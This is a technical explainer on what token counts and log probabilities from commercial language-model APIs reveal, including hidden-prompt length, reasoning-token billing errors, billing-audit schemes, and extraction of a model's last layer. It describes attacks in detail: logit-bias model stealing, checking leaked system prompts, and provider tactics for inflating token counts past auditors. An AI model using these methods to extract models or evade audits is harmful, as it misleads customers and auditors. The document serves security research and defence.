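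Control markers are the best test strings. Developers reserve them to mark things like the start of a text or of a speaker's turn, and a tokenizer encodes each of its own markers as a single token but splits another tokenizer's markers into ordinary pieces. Long numbers, emoji and non-Latin scripts also work well. Everyday English is much less useful. *AlienLM* (2026) compared tokenizers on 10,000 text samples and found an average of 618 tokens per sample for Llama 3 and only 1.4% more for Qwen 2.5. With a difference that small, two tokenizers will often give the same count for a short sentence. Rules of thumb such as "one token is about four characters" can't replace running the tokenizer, since *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that token counts vary considerably with the tokenizer and the kind of text. Some companies provide reference counts. Moonshot AI's *Estimate Tokens*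 documents an API endpoint that returns the token count for a request to a Kimi model.

Only the emoji string did not match GLM-4. davedean took this as a sign that Zhipu had revised the tokenizer, and so as support for a new model. That is possible, but the revision could have come with any version Zhipu had released since GLM-4, up to GLM 4.7.

davedean concluded that Pony Alpha was probably GLM-5, which was right. CGTN (2026) reported that Zhipu released GLM-5 late on 11 February, three days after davedean's post, and Kilo's *The Secret is Out*, from a coding-tool company that offered the model at launch, states that the two are the same. The token counts had only pointed to Zhipu, though. As davedean acknowledged, they could not distinguish GLM-5 from a hypothetical GLM-4.8, and the version number came from news that GLM-5 was due that month.

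### Shared tokenizers and shared weights

A tokenizer match, like the one between Composer 2 and Kimi, shows that two systems split text into tokens the same way, but not that they share weights.

It is also a mistake to treat a mismatch as proof that two models are unrelated. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested this by sending the same 30 texts to pairs of models on OpenRouter. For each text x_i, Chen subtracted one model's prompt count from the other's:

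d_i = c_B(x_i) − c_A(x_i)

The score of a pair is the share of texts for which d_i equals its most common value. Suppose four texts give counts of 12, 20, 31 and 9 on one model and 17, 25, 36 and 15 on the other. The differences d_i are 5, 5, 5 and 6, so the score is 0.75. A constant difference doesn't lower the score, since a longer hidden prompt on one model would produce one.

In a first batch of 12 model pairs, those from the same named family scored at least 0.79 and unrelated pairs at most 0.53. Chen set the threshold at 0.725 and tested it on 12 new pairs, but only six returned enough valid counts. Of those six, the two unrelated pairs correctly fell below the threshold, but so did two of the four related pairs. Two versions of Qwen3.8 scored 0.54, and two of DeepSeek V4 scored 0.43. Undated versions of the same two DeepSeek models had scored 0.79 in the first batch. A change in the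 tokenizer, chat format or route through OpenRouter could explain the drop, but Chen doesn't claim to know which.

With only four related pairs, the true detection rate could be from about 15% to 85%, but the two clear misses show that related models can have different counts. The six lost pairs came from a batch in which 189 requests failed, mostly because of rate limits, and 157 successful responses contained no prompt count. A program that recorded the missing values as disagreements would have classified models as unrelated because the account had exceeded its rate limits.

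### Merge rules and training data

Once an outsider has matched a model to a published tokenizer, they can learn about the text used to build that tokenizer. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats many thousands of times. The published file lists the merges in order, and the order shows which pairs were more common in the sample.

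In 2024 Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used this to estimate the mix of languages and types of text in the sample. The principle fits in one inequality. Take two pairs of letters, with invented frequencies. The first occurs 5 times per thousand letters in English and once in program code, and the second occurs twice in English and 6 times in code. If the procedure merged the first pair earlier, then it was at least as common in the whole sample. With e for the share of English and c for the share of code,

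5e + c ≥ 2e + 6c

If the sample contained nothing else, then e + c = 1, so English made up at least 62.5% of it. Each merge adds many such inequalities, and together they can confine the shares to a narrow range.

This method needs the ordered list of merges, which token counts alone don't provide. The estimate also applies to the tokenizer's training text. The developers may have trained the model on a different mix, particularly if they borrowed the tokenizer from another company.

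### The length of hidden input

The baseline that davedean subtracted is informative in its own right. A simple model of the prompt count is

C = h + f·m + u

Here u is the number of tokens in the customer's own text, m is the number of messages, f is the number of formatting tokens per message, and h is the number of other tokens billed. For example, if a customer sends a single one-token message, the provider bills 1,912 tokens, and the chat format accounts for 7 of them, then h is 1,904. Those tokens could be a system prompt, tool descriptions, a safety notice or notes from earlier conversations.

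Formatting normally accounts for only a few tokens. In the forum post *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, OpenAI's API counted 17 prompt tokens for two messages totaling seven words. If each word was one token, the format added ten. A customer can estimate f by adding messages with the same text one at a time and subtracting the text's own tokens from each increase in the count. Formatting that the service adds only once stays in h, and the customer can't distinguish it from a very short hidden prompt by the count alone.

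The remainder gives the length of the hidden text but almost no information about its content. If the tokenizer's list has 100,000 entries, the number of possible texts of 1,904 tokens has more than 9,500 digits. Comparing lengths can still be useful. If the remainder rises from 1,904 to 2,110 overnight, the provider has probably added about 200 tokens, and if it rises only when web search is on, the added text probably concerns the search tool. If two resellers offer the same model and one count is always 300 higher, one reseller is probably inserting its own instructions.

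Someone who knows the tokenizer can also use the length of the hidden input to test a supposed leak. Users often persuade a chatbot to recite its system prompt, and others object that the chatbot may have made it up. If the hidden input is 1,904 tokens long and the recited text is only 1,650, the text isn't the whole input. An exact match is good evidence that the text is genuine, because a made-up text equally likely to be any length from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens would match by luck only about once in 2,000 tries.

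A provider can prevent all of these inferences by billing only for the text the customer wrote, which leaves a remainder of zero however long the hidden prompt is. Although extra tokens are evidence of added text, a remainder of zero is therefore not evidence that the prompt arrived unaltered. A reseller can also rewrite the count, as Chen points out, or omit it.

### Counts of reasoning and cached tokens

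On the output side, most of the hidden text is the model's reasoning, which OpenAI bills along with the answer. In the "Say hello world" post, the model generated 192 reasoning tokens to answer "Hello, world!" In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens per answer token for four OpenAI models of the time.

Such counts show how much the model wrote, but not what it wrote or whether the extra effort improved the answer. They are most useful for comparing similar requests. If the average count for a fixed set of questions falls by half in a week, the provider may have changed the model or its default effort, and the customer has reason to check the quality of the answers.

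Some services leave the reasoning count out, but the other fields give it away. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a developer posted a usage record with 15 prompt tokens, 18 answer tokens and a total of 175. The missing 142 were presumably reasoning, since another Google service did list reasoning tokens for the same model. A reported zero is less reliable than a gap in the sum. In *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, a customer of the hosting company Groq describes responses that contained visible reasoning and a reasoning count of 0. A developer on Google's cloud had the same experience with the same model and asked, *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*

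Cached tokens are the part of a prompt for which the service reused stored results. A sample record in Qwen's *token counting* guide lists 1,480 of them. A positive count shows that the service has a cache and that the start of the prompt matched an earlier request. If a customer's first request contains only a few words but has hundreds of cached tokens, those tokens probably belong to a hidden prompt shared with other customers' requests. If the service doesn't report cached tokens, response time can sometimes reveal the reuse.

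### A contradiction in GPT-5.6 bills

Customers can sometimes catch an error in token counts by comparing them. In July 2026, Ben_B, who runs chess games between language models, described one such error in *Gpt-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Each request asked for a single chess move. One response had a reported 466,818 output tokens, including 21,064 reasoning tokens. The rest of the output should have been the answer, but the answer was only "d1d4".

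GPT-5.6 returned its reasoning in several pieces, 41 of them in this case, and the excess grew with their number. Ben_B and another user, dogleg, worked out a formula that fitted:

output ≈ R + R·(k + 1)/2 + visible answer

In the formula, R is the number of reasoning tokens and k is the number of pieces. The formula describes a counter that adds the running total after each piece instead of only the new piece's tokens. For three pieces of 500 tokens, the counter would add 500, 1,000 and 1,500, then add the correct total of 1,500, and so count 4,500 tokens for 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

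In a test by dogleg with 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven pieces and a four-token answer, the API returned 18,124, exactly as the formula predicted. The match was partly luck, since seven equal pieces can't add up to 3,624. The formula's typical error of 2.6% across Ben_B's 710 calls is better evidence. GPT-5.5 showed no excess in 1,269 similar calls.

Another possibility is that the model really generated the extra tokens and discarded them. When dogleg set a limit of 16,384 output tokens, the model stopped at exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens, but the record listed 273,250 output tokens. This is evidence against that explanation, though not conclusive, because the limit might apply only to the reasoning the service kept. Discarded drafts would also be unlikely to follow the formula so closely. Ben_B estimated that OpenAI charged about $320 for $36 worth of output. A support representative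 asked for request numbers and passed the case to a specialist team, but didn't confirm the diagnosis in those replies.

The users noticed the error because two fields disagreed. If the service had inflated the reasoning count by the same amount, the fields would have matched, and the only sign of the error would have been an implausibly large number.

### Auditing hidden reasoning

One proposed way to check the reasoning token count, *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), requires a trusted third-party auditor and a cooperative provider. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for every block and token. It combines the embeddings in a hash tree, a structure whose top value changes if any entry below it changes, and sends that value to the auditor so that later changes can be detected.

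The auditor asks for a sample of the entries and checks that they belong to the tree. This stops a provider from claiming tokens it has no entries for, but not from adding filler. The auditor therefore uses two small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks. If they fail, the auditor examines more, and it accuses the provider only if every round fails.

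CoIn detected an average of 94.7% of inflated records with three false tokens for every genuine one. With 10% false tokens, detection fell to 40.1%. Sun and colleagues note that a provider gains less from such small additions, though 10% of a large bill is still a lot of money. Honest providers also face some risk of being wrongly flagged. The network that compares blocks with answers misjudged about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning includes detours that don't contribute to the answer.

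*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PALACE, which trains small language models to estimate the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the prompt and answer alone. A router sorts each prompt by subject and selects a version of the predictor trained for that subject. The training examples have to come from the provider, since only the provider has complete records of its model's reasoning.

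One version of PALACE came within 33% of the true token count for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of programming tasks. An accurate bill for a mathematics problem would fall outside that range more than a third of the time, so a single discrepancy is weak evidence of overbilling. Errors partly cancel over many requests, and the predicted total for the mathematics set was off by about 7%. PALACE could therefore expose a provider that doubles its counts, but probably not one that adds 5%.

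### The proxy gap

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn against providers that disguise their filler, for example by using tokens from the genuine reasoning. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acted as a provider that knows how each audit works and tries to evade it. They attacked CoIn, PALACE and Velasco and colleagues' statistical auditor, which handles services that show the full reasoning text.

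They call the common weakness a proxy gap. An auditor can't observe how many tokens the model generated, so it checks something related, the proxy. A false report can pass this check. The provider also produces the evidence and can often run the check privately before submitting anything.

| Auditor | What it checks | How a false report passes | Average or net inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the reasoning fits the answer | The provider submits genuine reasoning many times over | 1,469% |
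| PALACE | Whether the count agrees with a prediction | The provider tampers with the predictor's training data | 247% |
| Statistical auditor | Whether the counts look right in aggregate | Small undercharges offset large overcharges | 51% |

The attack on CoIn repeats genuine blocks of reasoning. A copy fits the answer exactly as well as the original, so the provider can repeat the whole reasoning to raise the token count as far as CoIn's second check tolerates. The average inflation was 1,469%, which would turn an honest $100 bill into $1,569. When Hoque and colleagues added a few stray tokens to each copy to get past a filter for identical blocks, the attack still achieved 687% inflation.

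With PALACE, the auditor makes its prediction from an answer that the provider controls. Rewriting answers to make them longer raised the predictions by 30% on average. To produce the larger figure in the table, Hoque and colleagues needed access to the training examples. They put the words "Think harder" at the start of some answers and attached inflated token counts to them. The trained predictor then gave much higher estimates for answers that began that way. A customer might find the repeated phrase suspicious, but PALACE has no way to flag it.

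Showing the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same text can correspond to different token sequences. A model that has a token for "elephant" can also write the word as several shorter tokens. Velasco and colleagues' auditor estimates a likely count for each response and multiplies the evidence from each into a running score. It flags the provider only if the score exceeds 20. Hoque and colleagues added 10,000 tokens to the count for every tenth response and subtracted 41 from each of the others. Over ten responses the provider gains 9,631 tokens, but the nine small reductions keep the score below the threshold.

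A customer could probably catch this version by checking individual responses. The net inflation of 51% implies that an accurately counted response averaged about 1,900 tokens, or some 7,600 characters at four per token. An inflated count would be nearly 12,000 tokens, more than the number of characters in the text, which is impossible for ordinary English. The auditor misses this because it tests whether the counts are right overall, not whether each one is possible.

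Hoque and colleagues simulated all these attacks on public datasets and don't accuse any provider of using them, so their results cast doubt on the audits without showing that bills are false. They also tested some fixes. When the CoIn auditor chose its scoring network only after the provider had committed to the reasoning, at most 28% of fabricated blocks passed, compared with 73% when the provider knew the network in advance. This prevents the provider from testing fabrications against the network beforehand, but any false report that happens to look plausible still passes.

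A stronger solution is to count tokens inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of the processor that can sign a receipt the provider can't forge. The receipt would establish which token sequence the service processed for visible text, but a provider could still feed the counter invented text in place of hidden reasoning and get a valid receipt for it. To prevent this, the hardware would have to certify the model's computation as well as the count. Hoque and colleagues leave open how much overhead that would add at scale.

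## What log probabilities reveal about a model's width, precision and identity

Logprobs come from the model's last calculation and keep traces of its structure. With enough of them, an outsider can work out the model's hidden dimension, or width, which is the length of the vector that represents each token. Logprobs can also show how precisely the service stores its scores and, under some conditions, which model produced them. The most exact results date from early 2024, before OpenAI and Google restricted the API options that made them cheap to obtain.

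### Counting dimensions

Before it chooses a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector h with d entries. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row of d weights for every token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits:

z = Wh

A vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens while the model's width, d, is only a few thousand. The 100,000 logits therefore depend on a few thousand numbers, and most conceivable lists of logits can never occur.

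A toy model with d = 2 and four tokens makes this visible. Let the rows of W be (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (3, 1) for C and (0, 2) for D, so that C's logit is three times the first entry of h plus the second. Three prompts might give these values:

| Prompt | h | Logits of A, B, C, D | Logits minus their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 5, 4 | −2, −1, 2, 1 |
| 2 | (1, −2) | 1, −2, 1, −4 | 2, −1, 2, −3 |
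| 3 | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 7, 2 | −1, −2, 4, −1 |

An outsider sees logprobs, which are the logits shifted by a constant. Subtracting the mean removes that constant, so logits and logprobs both give the values in the last column. In every row of that column, C is −2 times B and D is B minus A, so anyone who knows A and B can compute C and D.

The third row is also a mixture of the first two (1.25 times the first plus 0.75 times the second), and the row for any further prompt would be too. The rank of a table is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, those that are mixtures of the rest. Here the rank is 2, which equals d. Two prompts would not have been enough to establish this, because two rows have a rank of at most 2 however wide the model is. We can tell the width only once new prompts stop raising the rank, which takes more than d prompts.

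In a real model, rounding errors keep any row from being an exact mixture of others. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. After the d-th value, where d is the model's width, the values drop sharply to the level of rounding error. For an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop appeared once they had sent slightly more than 2,048 prompts, and further prompts didn't move it.

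For five of six open models, the estimated width was within one of the true width. The estimate for GPT-2 Small was 757, but its designed width is 768. At its default precision, the model's hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions, so the method measured the width in use rather than the designed width. An outsider needs logits for only slightly more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary, as long as the tokens are the same for every prompt.

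### Recovering probabilities the API doesn't list

The logit-bias setting provides a way around the limit on how many tokens an API lists.

Let N be the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary, and let p be the unknown probability of some token t that the API doesn't list. The most likely token has the logprob y = z_top − ln N. Now the caller lowers t's logit by 1. Token t contributed pN to the sum and now contributes pN/e, so the new sum is

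N′ = N · (1 + (1/e − 1) · p)

The top token's own logit hasn't changed, but its logprob has, because the sum is smaller. If y′ is the new value, then y − y′ = ln(1 + (1/e − 1) · p), and therefore

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

If t has a probability of 0.01, the top token's logprob rises by about 0.0063, for example from −0.349 to −0.343. The caller learns t's probability from this change without seeing t in any response.

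The change is tiny for rare tokens. At a probability of one in a million, the logprob rises by 0.0000006, which is close to the limit of what the returned number can express. Carlini and colleagues got only about six bits of precision this way, or roughly two digits. They got 23 bits, about seven digits, from an API that lists five tokens. There the caller adds 100 to the logits of four tokens at once, which pushes them into the list next to the usual top token R. For each promoted token i,

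z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − 100

where y_i and y_R are the logprobs in the response. Four logits per request means 25,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000.

If an API accepts logit bias, a caller can recover the model's logits even when the API doesn't return logprobs. The caller raises a token's logit until the model picks that token. The smallest bias that achieves this equals the gap between the token's original logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. By testing many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests to 3.7 per logit.

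### The 2024 extractions

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used the five-token method to infer the widths of five of the company's models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
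| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had deprecated the first three models by publication, so the researchers saw no harm in disclosing their widths. OpenAI asked them to withhold the widths of the other two.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and tested it on another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). OpenAI's API could return different numbers for the same request, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. Combining outputs from different copies would have spoiled the calculation. The difference between the logprobs of the two most likely tokens doesn't change when the caller biases other tokens, so they used it to identify which copy had answered. For a model like this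 one, they estimated that a full set of outputs would cost about $500 if every request went to the same copy and about $2,700 with four copies.

From nearly 6,000 outputs, Finlayson and colleagues found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and because faulty outputs can only raise the rank. If 504 of the outputs had been corrupt, a width of 4,096 would have looked like 4,600. The guess may be right, but it has less support than the measurement. Widths are not always powers of two. The confirmed width of babbage-002 is 1,536, which is three times 512, and nine times 512 is 4,608, which lies inside the measured range.

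Their next inference was even weaker. Most known models with a width of 4,096 had around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. But the parameter count also depends on the number of layers. They also noted that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could be much larger in total.

Besides the last layer's number of columns, the singular value decomposition yields a matrix with the shape of W, but this matrix is W multiplied by an unknown d-by-d matrix G. No outsider can remove G entirely. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every h changes the row for C to (6, 1) and the first hidden vector to (0.5, 2), but C's logit is still 6 × 0.5 + 2 = 5. The earlier layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, can absorb certain changes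 of this kind, so two models with different last layers can return the same answer to every possible request.

G, which the outsider does not learn, is much smaller than W. In a model the size of babbage-002, G has about 2.4 million entries and W about 156 million. When Carlini and colleagues chose the G that fitted best, their copies of the last layers of ada and babbage matched the originals with an average error below 0.0007. By comparison, a matrix of random starting weights had an error of 0.02 in tests on open models.

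The data also indicated how two of the models normalise the hidden vector. Some models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and so removes one direction of variation. When Carlini and colleagues subtracted the average response from all the others, the rank fell by one for ada and babbage, as expected with LayerNorm. The main alternative, RMSNorm, leaves the rank unchanged.

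Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of stealing a model's last layer, and no obvious way to reach the layer before it. They still treated the finding as a vulnerability, told every service they knew to be affected, and deleted the extracted data.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI appeared to rely on the slowness of the remaining route, which doesn't use logprobs. OpenAI had closed a related gap in 2023, when it stopped returning logprobs for the tokens in the customer's prompt.

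### One logprob at a time

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what an outsider can still learn from an API that doesn't support logit bias and returns only the logprob of the token the model picked. Their system, NightVision (July 2026), estimates the model's width from these single values, then adds response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters.

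The rank calculation needs a table without gaps, in which every prompt has a value for the same tokens. An API that returns one random token per request fills such a table very slowly. NightVision uses what Ellis and colleagues call common-set prompting:

1. It looks for prompts after which almost anything could come next. Meaningless strings of Latin letters, Chinese characters, emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols work well, because the model has probably never seen them in training. A temperature of 2 spreads the probabilities further without affecting the rank.
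2. It sends each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times and records every token with its logprob.
3. It drops the prompts and tokens with the most gaps until a complete table remains. The remaining tokens are the common set. The table must have at least d prompts and should have more than d tokens.
4. It looks for the point where the table's independent directions of variation fade into noise, and rounds the result to a multiple of 128, since nearly all developers choose such widths.

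A simplified calculation shows why so many samples are needed. Suppose all 100,000 tokens were equally likely. After a million draws per prompt, the chance that a given token has never appeared for a given prompt is e^−10, or about 0.005%. The chance that it has appeared for all 20,000 prompts is then about 40%, so some 40,000 tokens appear for every prompt. With half a million draws per prompt, the chance that a token is missing for a given prompt rises to 0.7%, and practically no token appears for every prompt. Dropping the worst prompts makes this decline less abrupt, but real probabilities are uneven, so rare tokens take longer to appear than this calculation suggests.

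Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters and widths from 576 to 4,096. The average error was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. Mixture-of-experts models did best, with an average error of 9%. For a group of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the average error was about 40% even after roughly 800 billion tokens. The worst cases, with errors of 49% to 64%, were conventional models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families.

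An error of 23% is large for this purpose, since the first LLaMA models had widths of 4,096 and 5,120 at neighbouring sizes, only 25% apart. Estimates are also likely to be too low, because a table with too few common tokens can't show the full rank, so an estimate from an incomplete search is better read as a lower bound. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the maximum budget was too small, and the signs that NightVision uses to locate the width lay well below the true value of 4,096.

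The median budget was about 4 × 10^11 tokens per model, which costs $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, or $40,000 at 10 cents. Ellis and colleagues put the cost at 12 to 190 times that of the method with logit bias. At about 40 tokens per request, the median budget corresponds to 10 billion requests, which would take 116 days at 1,000 requests per second. Few customers have a rate limit that high, and a provider would very likely notice 10 billion requests made of Braille and emoji.

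### What current APIs return

Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers now "expose only the single logit for each decoded token" and no longer allow logit bias. The first half of this claim doesn't match a survey by Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*:

| Service | Probabilities in the response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None |
| Anthropic Claude | None |
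| Azure OpenAI | 5 most likely tokens |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | 20 most likely tokens |
| Google Gemini | 20 most likely tokens |

None of the five returns exactly one log probability per generated token. GPT-5 and Claude return none, so common-set prompting can't work on them. The other three return more than NightVision assumes. Cohere, a smaller provider, does match this assumption, returning log probabilities only for the generated tokens. The claim about logit bias is also too broad, since OpenAI's API reference still documents the setting, although support differs between models.

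OpenAI's API poses another obstacle because, according to its reference, it returns the placeholder −9999.0 for any token outside the 20 most likely. NightVision deliberately uses prompts that spread the probability over thousands of tokens, so most of the sampled tokens would come back with the placeholder. Ellis and colleagues didn't face this restriction because they ran the models themselves with open software.

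Sources disagree about whether Google still gave access to logprobs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that did, and only for a handful of models. Liu and colleagues list 20 logprobs for Gemini without naming a version. Google did return logprobs for Gemini 2.0, so the two accounts may refer to different models or dates. Both describe access as narrower than in early 2024. NightVision shows that a single logprob can be informative, but it hasn't shown that the newest commercial models are exposed to this method.

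### Number formats

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and smaller formats leave larger gaps between the values they can represent. The 32-bit format FP32 has steps of about 0.0000001 near 1. The 16-bit format BF16, common in machine learning, has steps of about 0.008 near 1 and only 65,536 possible values. FP16 is another 16-bit format, and FP8 uses eight bits. Providers choose smaller formats to save memory and time, and they rarely disclose which one they use.

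Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, that 20 logprobs from a single response can reveal the numerical format of the logits. The logits lie on a coarse grid of values that their format can represent. To compute the logprobs, the service subtracts the same constant from every logit, usually in FP32, which moves them all off the grid by the same distance.

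For example, a number format might hold only multiples of 0.25, and a response might contain logprobs of −0.87, −1.12 and −2.62. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but adding 1.87 to each gives 1.00, 0.75 and −0.75, which all are. If no such constant existed, the logits could not have come from this format.

The search is short for BF16 because the first logit must be one of 65,536 values, each of which implies one possible constant. The program adds that constant to the other 19 logprobs and checks whether the results fit the format's grid, with a small allowance for rounding. It starts with the coarsest format and stops at the first one that fits. A typical BF16 value has about a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting an FP8 grid, so the chance that 20 values all fit by luck is around 1 in 10^30.

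Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, and Gemini 2.0 used FP32. The BF16 results are more convincing because the pattern behind them is unlikely to arise by chance. The program reports FP32 when no coarser grid fits, which could also happen if a service applied any 32-bit adjustment to BF16 logits before computing the probabilities. The two common versions of FP8 are also hard to distinguish using a single response, because the same logprobs sometimes fit both with different constants.

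The result applies only to the logits. A provider can store a model's weights in one format, run most of its layers in another and convert the logits to a third. A change from FP32 to BF16 suggests that the provider changed something about the last step, but it doesn't show that the provider compressed the whole model.

### Telling models apart

The rules in the toy table, C = −2B and D = B − A, follow from one particular W, and a model with different weights would follow different rules. Finlayson and colleagues used this difference to identify models in 2024. They took one full list of logits from a training snapshot of a small open model, Pythia-70M, and tried to write it as a mixture of outputs from each of several snapshots and related models in turn. This worked only for the snapshot that had produced the list, and failed even for the snapshots just before and after it. The test doesn't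 require the prompt, but it does require a value for every token in the vocabulary. It also can't rule out forgery, because anyone who can extract the rules through the API can invent numbers that obey them.

Their later paper adds a constraint that is much harder to imitate. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden vector just before the last step, which fixes its length. In the toy table, every h has a length of √5, so A² + B² = 5 in every row of the last column. A forger who knew only the two linear rules might offer A = 2, B = 2, C = −4 and D = 0. These numbers obey both rules, but A² + B² is 8. The permitted values of A and C lie on an ellipse, A² + C²/4 = 5, and in a real model the permitted outputs lie on the equivalent of an ellipse in thousands of dimensions.

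A verifier who knows a model's last layer can check an output by reversing the layer's stretching and rotation and measuring the length of the resulting vector. Finlayson and colleagues tried this with four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and an earlier snapshot of one of them. They first adjusted each output to satisfy the linear constraints of the model they were testing it against. The model that produced the output was still the closest match, by several orders of magnitude.

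To reconstruct the ellipse, a forger would need about d(d + 3)/2 outputs from a model of width d, which is 5 for the toy model and 8,394,752 for a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the outputs would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, using 4,650 as an upper limit for its width. For a model with a width of 8,192 at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, the outputs would cost over $16 million.

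The forger must then fit the ellipse, which takes time proportional to the sixth power of the model's width d, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues measured the fitting time for widths up to 256 and extrapolated to four years for babbage-002 and about 16,000 years for a 70-billion-parameter model. They warn against taking these estimates literally. A better algorithm could reduce them, and the difficulty of fitting the ellipse is a much weaker protection than a cryptographic guarantee.

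One proposed use is settling disputes. A provider would deposit its ellipse with a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's logprobs against the ellipse. Ordinary customers can't run this check themselves because the ellipse is secret. The check also verifies each list of logprobs separately, so a dishonest user could save many genuine lists and arrange them so that their top tokens spell out a text the model never wrote. A failed match doesn't show that a different model answered, either, because any change to the weights changes the ellipse.

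A provider could offer a similar check without publishing any probabilities. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. The toy model's four tokens can be ordered in 24 ways, but the model can produce at most 12 of them, whatever its hidden vector. A real model can produce only a vanishingly small share of all possible orders. The test can also detect very small changes to a model's weights. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than 0.00013, a small model could no longer produce any of 100 full rankings it had produced before.

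The word "unforgeable" in the title has a narrow meaning. The proof shows that finding a last layer that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case. In a small experiment with 128 tokens and a width of 64, attempts to fit more than 50 rankings also generally failed. It is still unknown whether someone could fake a single convincing ranking without reconstructing the layer.

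Publishing complete rankings would also be risky because an outsider could use them to approximate the last layer, though too coarsely to forge the signature. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues recommend publishing a list short enough to prevent this but long enough to identify the model. For the open model Olmo 3 8B, it took a list of 2,481 tokens to distinguish one ranking from anything its instruction-trained version could produce. The longest list offered by any service in Liu and colleagues' survey has 20 tokens, so none of those services supports such a check.

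### Defences and what they cost

Most defences remove or blur something that honest customers also use.

| Defence | Effect on inference | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops the 2024 methods | They can no longer nudge the model towards or away from particular words |
| Replace it with a list of forbidden tokens | Stops the 2024 methods | They can ban words but not make them more likely |
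| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | Makes extraction about ten times as expensive | Small, except for those who need both |
| Limit biased requests per prompt | Prevents the caller from collecting enough logits | The provider must track requests across all accounts, which raises privacy concerns |
| Remove logprobs | Stops common-set prompting, the precision test and the ellipse check | They lose confidence values and a way to check the model |
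| Add noise to logprobs | Hides the number format, and the width if the noise is strong enough | Probabilities become less exact |
| Add false dimensions to the last layer | Makes the model look wider | Answers barely change, but auditors get a wrong width |
| Use a last layer without the bottleneck | Ends the rank argument | None directly, but the provider may have to train a new model |

Forbidding users from combining logit bias and logprobs is a weaker defense than it may look, because even at ten times the 2024 price, finding the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model would cost $2,000 to $8,000, which a competitor could easily afford.

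Carlini and colleagues consider a list of forbidden tokens sufficient, but the list needs a length limit if the API also returns logprobs. Otherwise, a caller could forbid the 20 tokens returned, see the next 20, and repeat. OpenAI capped logit bias at 300 tokens at the time. The same cap on forbidden tokens would stop the caller far short of the thousand or more tokens that the rank calculation needs for most models.

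A provider can hide a model's number format by adding noise to the log probabilities it returns. BF16 values near 1 are about 0.008 apart, so the noise there has to be about that large, which changes a probability by less than 1% of its value. The provider should add the same noise whenever a request repeats, because a caller could otherwise average it away.

A provider can mislead outsiders about a model's width by adding false dimensions instead of withholding data. Carlini and colleagues widened the last layer of GPT-2 Small with extra weights and fed them random noise, which made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. Customers would hardly notice a difference in the answers, but an auditor who used the width to check which model a provider runs would reach a false conclusion.

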